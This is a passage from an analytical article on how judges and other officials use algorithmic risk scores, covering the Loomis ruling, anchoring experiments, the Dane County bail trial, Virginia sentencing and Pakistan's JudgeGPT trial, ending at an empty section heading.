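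The secret formula behind COMPAS was probably not very sophisticated. One study found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well. A defence lawyer could have argued about a formula like that in court if the company had published it. COMPAS was not especially accurate either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that reported the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

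### Eric Loomis's sentence

In early 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, saying he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent, two of the less serious charges. The prosecutors dropped the other three, on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

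Loomis scored high on all three bars. In his presentence report, the corrections department warned readers not to use the scores to decide how harsh the sentence should be or whether it should include prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in choosing the right sentence. The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

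Wisconsin had already tried a written warning before its highest court designed one. Horne had a document that said not to use the score to decide whether to impose a prison sentence, but he cited the score when he imposed one.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that the score had only corroborated his other findings and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it.

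### The three arguments and the ruling

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis made three arguments based on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

Loomis argued first that a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that nobody can check a secret formula. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, could verify the 21 questions and answers in it, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. He could therefore check the formula's inputs (the $x$'s), but not the weights it gave them (the $b$'s).

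Loomis also argued that using a score based on group data violated his right to an individualized sentence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score might violate that right, but held that a judge who weighs the score with other factors has more information about the individual.

Loomis's last argument was about gender. He thought COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared men with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its account because the program's method was a trade secret. The court decided that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Secrecy did its clearest harm in the case here, because the court approved a feature of the program that neither side could describe with confidence.

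The court upheld the sentence without dissent. A judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone can live safely in the community. But the judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

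These distinctions are hard to apply. In Loomis's case, deciding whether he could live safely under supervision was nearly the same as deciding whether to imprison him. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the opinion's sophistication but told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

The court also accepted Horne's assurance that the score had made no difference. Horne may have been right, since Loomis had twelve arrests and had been returned to custody at least five times while on parole. But in an experiment where people rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter, most of them also said that the number was irrelevant.

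### The warning

The court ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and include five cautions:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
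- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court wanted the list updated as evidence came in. The ruling was an early attempt to build humility into a procedure. It limited the tool's role, required a statement of its weaknesses, and obliged the judge to find other grounds for the sentence. Its weakness is that it requires little of anyone except the reader. Wisconsin could keep using COMPAS for sentencing without ever doing the missing study. The company announced the decision under the headline *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*.

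*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicted that the warning would fail. Judges would learn that critics existed but not how strong the criticisms were, and they had no way to find out. They were also under pressure to use the scores because professional bodies and some state laws endorsed them. Anchoring could add to the scores' influence. The comment favored excluding secret tools, or restricting their use until more studies were available.

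The first of these objections is the strongest. How much weight to give a machine's estimate depends on the size of its typical error, and the cautions suggest that the error is large but give no figure. On race, they don't make clear which way to adjust the estimate. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Such disputes are difficult partly because two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates.

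Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of people rated high-risk and 30 per cent of those rated low-risk go on to reoffend, so a rating means the same thing in both. In the first group, 50 people in 100 are rated high-risk, compared with 20 in 100 in the second. Among people who never reoffend, 20 out of 55 in the first group (36 per cent) were rated high-risk, compared with 8 out of 64 in the second (12.5 per cent). A judge who marks down high scores in the first group will make the predictions less accurate, while one who leaves them alone accepts the unequal false alarms. The caution that "some studies have raised questions" doesn't help a judge choose between these options.

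Justice Shirley Abrahamson proposed a more demanding requirement, that judges explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. This would be harder to skim over than a written warning. But Abrahamson also admitted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS, had got few answers from the lawyers, and had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge with a page of cautions would be in a worse position to understand the tool.

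It is hard to tell from their sentences whether Wisconsin judges follow the ruling. In a student thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that COMPAS levels in the state may not correspond to sentence length, and took this as a sign that judges need standardised training. It could equally be a sign that judges are following the ruling, since the court had said that the scores must not determine the severity of a sentence.

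### Experiments with altered scores

In 2019 Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo tested how COMPAS scores affect people's predictions. They recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County. Each profile gave the person's race, sex, age, charge and past record. A third saw only the profiles, a third also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw the profiles and scores with the Wisconsin caution about minority offenders. Participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They earned $1, plus a $2 bonus if they got more than 65 per cent of the predictions right.

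People without the score were right 54.2 per cent of the time, people with it 51.0 per cent, and people with the score and the caution 53.5 per cent. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65 per cent of the time, but people who saw its score did no better than people who didn't.

In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo altered the scores. One group saw each defendant's score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, with scores limited to between 0 and 10. For the same 40 defendants, the first group's own risk ratings averaged 3.88 and the second group's averaged 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo reported an anchoring index of 0.57. The averages alone are consistent with an index from about 0.35 to 0.69, depending on how many scores were cut off at those limits. Even the low end is similar to the results with prosecutors' demands.

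This links anchoring to machine output, but unlike the dice, a real COMPAS score has some predictive value. Participants who were right 54 per cent of the time had good reason to rely on a program that was right 65 per cent of the time, but they relied on false scores too. They could hardly have avoided this, because they had only a few lines about each defendant and no way to tell that a score was three points off.

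The two results look inconsistent, since people who move so far towards a better predictor ought to become more accurate. The explanation may be that a rating can move a long way without changing a yes-or-no answer. Somebody who predicts a new crime for anyone rated 5 or above will give the same answer at 9 and at 6. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi report a bail experiment in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* in which laypeople changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the machine's advice, although the advice presumably agreed with many of their first predictions. If this is right, machine anchors may matter less for bail, where the basic choice is to release or detain, than for sentences, which can shift by a month at a time.

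All of this is weak evidence about judges. In a pilot, the Vaccaro and Waldo survey took about 15 minutes, or 22 seconds per defendant. A judge has a file, hears lawyers on both sides, must give reasons, and decides on a sentence rather than predicting a future crime. Vaccaro and Waldo answered that expertise seldom protects people from anchors, and cited a 1987 study in which a house's asking price influenced estate agents' valuations almost as strongly as students' (anchoring indices of 0.41 and 0.48). Their reply is fair about the mental process, but it doesn't show that judges with a full file would rely on a score as heavily as people who had little other information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed later studies of real courts and found no evidence of over-reliance.

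Experiments with lay people have also made human prediction look better than it is. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a result that critics of the software emphasized. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the result came from the study's design, which told participants after each prediction whether they were right. People in later studies did considerably worse without that feedback, which judges rarely get.

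### A judge against an AI

People might follow a score because it is a number or because a machine produced it. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) examined the second possibility in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. Participants read about a killing and were told that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law had the same information, but one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. The participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

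In the first experiment's case, a woman had strangled her husband, either after years of his violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, who was either terminally ill and wanted to die or had been pressing him to leave the house. The researchers expected people to side with the human judge when the case called for sympathy, but found no such preference in either experiment. The circumstances mattered a great deal, with averages of 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the wife fed up with her husband's illness, but whether the judge or the AI had asked for prison made no detectable difference.

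This was surprising because earlier studies had mostly found that people trusted human judges more. Watamura and colleagues suggest that familiarity with tools such as ChatGPT may have reduced distrust of AI. However, the two recommendations always conflicted, and no group decided without advice. If both recommendations had strongly influenced people, the effects would have cancelled out, and the result would look the same as if everyone had ignored both. The experiments therefore show that people deferred roughly equally to each, but not how much they deferred. More than half of the participants in each experiment also failed questions about what they had just read, which left 787 of 1,735 and 860 of 1,731 for the analysis.

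### Testing the warning itself

Vaccaro and Waldo used only one of the five cautions. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises a fuller test by Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in which 878 American laypeople who had served on juries decided on bail in fifty past cases. The researchers knew what each defendant had done over the next two years.

The Wisconsin warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence in those estimates, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the people who reoffended. Putting the warnings into plain language or adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference. The researchers then gave participants feedback, paid them for correct answers, and added strong graphical warnings. This combination made participants follow the machine less,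 but they rejected its advice more often when it was closer to the truth.

That last result counts against warnings in general, since a stronger one might have seemed the obvious improvement. A general warning lowers trust in all of a machine's output without identifying which answers are wrong. These participants were also laypeople, and judges might benefit more from the warnings, but legal training would not show them which defendants the formula had misjudged.

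### When staff resisted a wrong score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better without being given a warning. They answer a hotline for reports of abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that summarises official records about a family in a score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

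The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had calculated some scores from false inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. The staff who then visited the families tended to agree with the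 workers' decisions, opening a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

The workers weren't simply ignoring the program, since after it arrived they investigated 71 per cent of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 per cent before. But they could still listen to the caller and open the county's records, which held the right information even when the program had read a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. Forming their own view of the family from better evidence was enough, even if they didn't know that anything was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who had never worked without the score, would do as well.

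The result has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, the study was retrospective, and the workers still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. Outside the highest scores, they also showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

The county's problem was in the $x$'s, the facts about one family, and a worker who looked at the records could make up for it. A judge with a full presentence report could do the same for a miscounted arrest. Four of the five cautions in the Loomis warning concern other problems: hidden weights, group data, possible racial disparity and a formula that nobody had checked in Wisconsin. These may show up only across hundreds of cases, so a judge who reads one file carefully will probably not see them.

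## Risk scores in Dane County and Virginia courts

The experiments on COMPAS scores and the Loomis warning tested laypeople with little at stake. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a different score with the officials who decide real cases.

PBS Wisconsin describes one such decision. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a fight with his fiancée, had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted him to pay $300 for his release, and the public defender asked for a second chance without payment. The court commissioner, the judicial officer who handles first hearings in the county, said it was a close call and released him without payment, speaking of a decision to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

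The commissioner may have deferred to the score, or might have made the same decision without it. No one can tell which from a single case, but a trial that withholds the score in half of the cases can show how it affects decisions on average.

### The score and the trial

The Public Safety Assessment rates people the police have just arrested. It uses nine factors, including age, the current charge, past convictions and missed hearings, but not race or gender. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent offence. A second formula, which each county adapts to its own laws and policies, turns these into a recommendation. In Dane County the main choice is between cash bail and a "signature bond", where the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing. The weights in this formula are public,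 unlike those in COMPAS. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, write that the commissioner is free to ignore the recommendation.

The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated a score for each. They gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts for even-numbered cases, and no printout for odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into one group. Imai, Jiang and colleagues believe this was the first randomized trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

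In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence described the person's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor added details about the arrest or the person's record. The commissioner therefore had much more information to weigh alongside the score than the participants in the COMPAS experiments did.

The trial compares a commissioner's decisions with and without the score. The score alone did not set bail for any group of defendants, but researchers can work out the recommendation it would have produced for each one.

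Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The lawyers on both sides also saw the printout, so it may have influenced the commissioners partly through what the lawyers asked for, much as a prosecutor's demand affected defence lawyers in the anchoring experiments. The same commissioners also decided cases both with and without the printout. If seeing it half the time taught them to apply the formula's reasoning in the other cases, the comparison would understate its effect. Imai and colleagues looked for carry-over from earlier cases and found no sign of it.

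### What 70 per cent agreement means

The published analyses cover only the first hearing for each of 1,891 people from the first year of the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, gives the number of cases in which the commissioner and the formula agreed. The percentages in the last row are calculated from those counts.

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
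|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Only the formula chose bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the commissioner chose bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time when they had not seen it. The printout raised this by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase probably lies between 2 and 10 points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate for those who saw the score, but the counts put it at 75.5.)

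An agreement rate of 70 per cent is therefore not enough to show that the commissioners deferred to the formula. Some agreement is inevitable, because the commissioners ordered signature bonds in most cases and the formula recommended them in most cases. If the commissioners had imposed bail just as often but on people picked at random, they would still have matched the formula about 57 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining agreement probably arises because the commissioners and the formula use the same facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants. If commissioners also decide mainly on a few facts from the record, they will often reach the formula's answer on their own.

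Two courts might both follow their risk score's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases. Without the score, judges in the first court would still have made the recommended decision in 70 per cent of cases, but judges in the second would have done so in only 40 per cent. The score changed many decisions in the second court and perhaps none in the first, yet both courts' records would show the same rate of agreement. Researchers can distinguish the two only with a comparison group, or something close to one.

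In Dane County, the risk score had a modest influence, and commissioners remained willing to reject harsh recommendations. Where the formula recommended cash bail, they imposed it in 43 per cent of cases without seeing the score and 52 per cent after seeing it. Commissioners issued 705 signature bonds in each group, so the score seems to have changed which defendants had to pay, with little effect on the number who did.

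### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Researchers have to count mistakes to find out whether the decisions got better. A commissioner can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new offence, or demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The first mistake appears in police records if there is an arrest, but the second can't be observed, because nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. This is the selective-labels problem, in which decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

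People who had to pay bail might not have behaved like people with similar records who did not have to pay, so data on the second group can't reliably fill the gap. The commissioner may have demanded bail because of something outside the record that also bears on how a person would have behaved, such as a threat in the police officer's account.

Random assignment offers a way round this. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 cases to be handled without a score and 100 with one, and gives 75 signature bonds in each group. If 20 of the 75 people commit a new offence in the group without the score, and 17 do in the group with it, the score has reduced the first kind of mistake by 3.

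Now let $N$ be the number in each hundred who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows $N$, but it should be about the same in both groups, because chance decided who went into which. Without the score, 55 of these people got a signature bond, so the other $N - 55$ had to pay bail needlessly. With the score, the number is $N - 58$. The change is

$$(N - 58) - (N - 55) = -3$$

whatever $N$ may be. Total mistakes have fallen by 6. The method shows how much the errors changed but not how common they were. If $N$ is 60, needless bail fell from 5 cases to 2, and if $N$ is 75, it fell from 20 to 17. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove the general version and apply it to the trial.

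The real changes were small. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 211 of the 943 people in the group without the score got a signature bond and then committed a new offence, and 494 got one and did not. In the group with the score, the numbers were 202 and 503 out of 948. Subtracting as in the example, total mistakes fell by a little under 2 percentage points. The margin of error on this rough calculation is about 7 points either way, so chance could easily produce that difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or for men, women, white or non-white people separately.

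The researchers also found no clear sign that commissioners with the printout got better at rejecting its bad recommendations. These results give a court little reason to expect a large improvement, but they do not rule out a small one.

### The score without the commissioner

Comparing commissioners with the score alone is harder, because a person decided every case. In 195 cases from the group without printouts, the formula recommended bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond. Records show how many of those people stayed out of trouble, and each one is a needless bail order that the formula would have added. In another 89 cases, only the commissioner wanted bail, and we don't know what would have happened if the formula had been followed. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the results under the most and least favourable assumptions about such cases, which gives a range for the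 difference.

Even allowing for that range, the score alone would have demanded needless bail substantially more often than the commissioners did. It showed no significant advantage in catching people who went on to offend. For non-white defendants, its total error rate was also significantly higher. (Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers gave the same facts, was harsher than the commissioners too.)

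Whether the commissioners or the score did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new offences, the commissioners did better if a needless bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offender. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly better.

This counts against the recommendations more than against the risk scores behind them. The formula recommended bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while commissioners working alone imposed it in 25 per cent. Dane County chose the score at which its recommendations switched from signature bonds to bail. A higher threshold would have produced more lenient recommendations from the same scores, but would also have missed more offenders.

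### The full trial

The 1,891 cases are about 40 per cent of those in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for all 30 months. Commissioners again moved modestly towards the recommendations. The effect was clearest among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence. Of these, 58 per cent got a signature bond without the printout and 45 per cent with it. Commissioners asked most of the others for $500 or less.

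The score did not significantly change rates of new offences, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New offences occurred in 27 per cent of cases without the score and 28 per cent with it. Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The score may have been poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also do little to change behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail, so even perfect predictions would have prevented few offences.

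If the first explanation is right and the score contains little information, commissioners should have given it almost no weight. They gave it enough to demand bail from 13 more people in every 100 who scored 5, so their modest response looks less like healthy independence. Danser and colleagues found no harm from the score overall, and people with low scores got easier terms, but those who had to find bail money may still have considered themselves harmed.

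The one strong effect in Greiner and colleagues' interim report was that bail varied less in type and amount when commissioners had the printout. Anyone worried about inconsistency between judges might welcome this, but it is an improvement only if the score ranks people by risk roughly correctly.

Few courts test a tool this carefully, but Dane County expanded its use before it had the final results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) reports that the county decided to print the score for all eligible defendants from January 2020, once the planned trial period had ended. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results four years later, in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

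### Virginia's sentencing scores

A bail decision is supposed to depend largely on a prediction. A sentence also has to reflect how much the person is to blame, so judges have more reasons to depart from a risk score.

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended range. Judges could ignore both recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the results. Most of the figures below come from an earlier working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

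Virginia had no randomized trial, but its cutoffs allowed a similar comparison. People who score just below a cutoff are much like those who score just above it, but only one group gets the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just inside the low-risk range were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34 per cent longer. The recommendations clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

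Virginia had hoped to send fewer low-risk people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentencing for offenders who were eligible for a risk score with changes for those who were not. Nonviolent offenders with low scores served less time and those with high scores served more, so the overall use of prison stayed the same. If the scores had directed prison time to the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did.

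Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less blameworthy. Relative to older defendants, the scores made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up and lengthened their sentences by 12 per cent. If judges had followed every recommendation, those increases would have been 15 points and 53 per cent.

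Judges thus cancelled roughly three quarters of the extra severity that the scores would have brought for young defendants. Many of these overrides were mistakes as predictions of reoffending, but they may have been right as sentences, and data on reoffending cannot prove otherwise. This makes appropriate reliance hard to measure in sentencing, because judging whether it was "right" to follow the score assumes that the sentence has the same purpose the score is designed to serve.

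Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from Virginia's recommendations. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect of the scores on racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white. Similarly, Dutch participants went along with a low score more readily when a teacher had a Moroccan name. In both cases, the freedom to override the scores was a source of unequal treatment.

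The influence of Virginia's scores faded over time. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find them useful. One would expect automation bias to increase the scores' influence, as judges became familiar with the tool and checked it less. The scores also contained limited information. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers could explain less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

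### When a score provides cover

Virginia designed the sex offender scores to allow longer sentences, never shorter ones, yet sentences for sex offenders fell on average after the state introduced them. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, because they could partly blame the score if someone they released reoffended. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than locking up someone who would not have.

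Evidence from Kentucky fits this idea. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, the judges' decisions changed although the algorithm's predictions had not. New information about the defendant therefore cannot explain the change. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge.

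Pressure can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

In the anchoring experiments, a number changed the judge's estimate. Here, a recommendation may instead change how willing the judge is to act on an estimate, without changing the estimate itself. Teaching judges about cognitive bias would not prevent this.

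### Overrides that beat the algorithm

Frequent overrides are reassuring only if judges override the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether they do, using bail decisions in an American city. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's summary of their work, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so differences between judges' results reflect the judges rather than their defendants. Random assignment also helps with the selective-labels problem, because a lenient judge releases some of the people whom a strict one would have held.

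According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, then trained a model to predict each group's decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the facts included homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts improved the model's predictions for the better judges but made its predictions for the others worse. The better judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The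 weaker judges were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

Both groups looked beyond the score, but the better judges picked more useful facts. Similarly, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught some wrong scores because they had better evidence about the family. Extra evidence is not enough, though, because a judge can rely on the wrong facts. An out-of-state address sounds like a sensible reason to worry that someone will flee, and a judge who relies on it may never find out that it is a poor one.

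The study covered 62 judges, so the successful group had only about six members, too few to show reliably what makes a judge good at overriding. Telling every judge how their own overrides had turned out would be more practical for a court.

These results are compatible with those from Dane County, where people did better than the score, because the algorithms, cities and comparisons were different. The Dane County researchers compared all of the commissioners' decisions with a set of recommendations that happened to be strict, while Angelova and colleagues looked specifically at what judges added by overriding. Recommendations can be too harsh on average even if the people correcting them choose the wrong cases to correct.

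### Have judges relied too much on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review finds no evidence that judges use these tools as mental shortcuts. It relies mainly on the frequent overrides, the lack of any change in errors in Dane County, and the fading influence in Virginia. The review also cites wider but weaker evidence from an analysis of 22 studies, in which risk assessment tools were associated with less imprisonment, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 40 per cent of defendants would go to jail or prison without the tools, that ratio corresponds to about 30 per cent with them. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

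The review convincingly shows that judges do not defer wholesale to the formula. If they had simply signed what it recommended, agreement in Dane County would have been near 100 per cent, not 75.5, and most of Virginia's low-risk offenders would have received an alternative to prison. But over-reliance ordinarily means following the machine when it is wrong, and a small average effect can hide many such cases. Dane County's commissioners demanded bail more often from people with high scores and less often from people with low ones, although the score seems to have predicted little. Kentucky's judges responded strongly to recommendations that contained no new information. Judges can also rely too much on the machine in some cases and too little in others, as the overrides in Angelova and colleagues' study suggest many of them do.

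The evidence comes from a handful of tools, almost all in the United States. The review covers mostly studies in English from 2010 to 2025, and its search was not exhaustive. It also excludes software that summarises documents or drafts text. A risk score is easy to set aside because it is one number based on a few recorded facts and comes with no argument. A judge who disagrees with it only has to explain the case, whereas one who disagrees with a fluent draft from a language model has to find the flaw in its reasoning and write a replacement, which takes time that a busy court may not have.

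## Pakistan's trial of an AI assistant for judges

Since 2024, some trial judges in Pakistan have been able to use JudgeGPT, a language-model chatbot that looks up the law, answers questions, and summarises, edits and writes text. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) tested it with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. Their experiment covered 1,559 trial judges, about half of Pakistan's total, in 118 district courts.

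The judges in the trial need help more than most judges do. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 1.86 million cases were pending in its district courts in 2024. The average judge in the trial decided about 115 cases a month.

### How JudgeGPT draws on Pakistani law

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. To keep it from relying on memory, the developers gave it a collection of 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes. When a judge types a question, a search program finds the ten passages that match it best and adds them to the question before the model answers. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases from the collection. Its answers have footnotes that open the source passages.

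This makes invented cases less likely and easier to spot, but other mistakes are still possible. The search program ranks passages by the keywords they share with the question, so it can miss the leading case if the court used different words, and the judge would see no sign on the screen that a case is missing. The assistant may also cite a real judgment for a claim that the judgment does not support.

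### Three groups of judges

Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned judges to three groups. All three groups took a course of six 90-minute evening lectures, with homework and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summarising and drafting, and checking its output against the sources. The generic course covered legal search tools, machine learning, and the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT.

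| | JudgeGPT, targeted course | JudgeGPT, generic course | Generic course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges assigned | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Logins per judge after 40 weeks | nearly 60 | about 20 | none |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | over 200 | under 50 | none |
| Judges in the survey results | 870 | 95 | 105 |

The groups are unequal because the academy wanted most judges to have the targeted course.

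The platform logged every login and prompt. Judges given the targeted course sent at least four times as many prompts as those given the generic one, though some of these prompts were homework, because the targeted course's assignments required using AI. Across both groups combined, the number of people logging in later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 account holders in May 2026. Those 234 sent an average of 14 prompts each that month. Judges may have moved to newer chatbots or lost interest.

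In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The figure was 13 percentage points higher in the targeted group. A larger share of that group answered the survey (73 per cent, against 53 and 58 per cent in the others), which could distort the comparison if judges who were enthusiastic about AI were more likely to answer. Allowing for this, Mehmood and colleagues put the difference between 2 and 32 points.

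### The 1,848 extra cases

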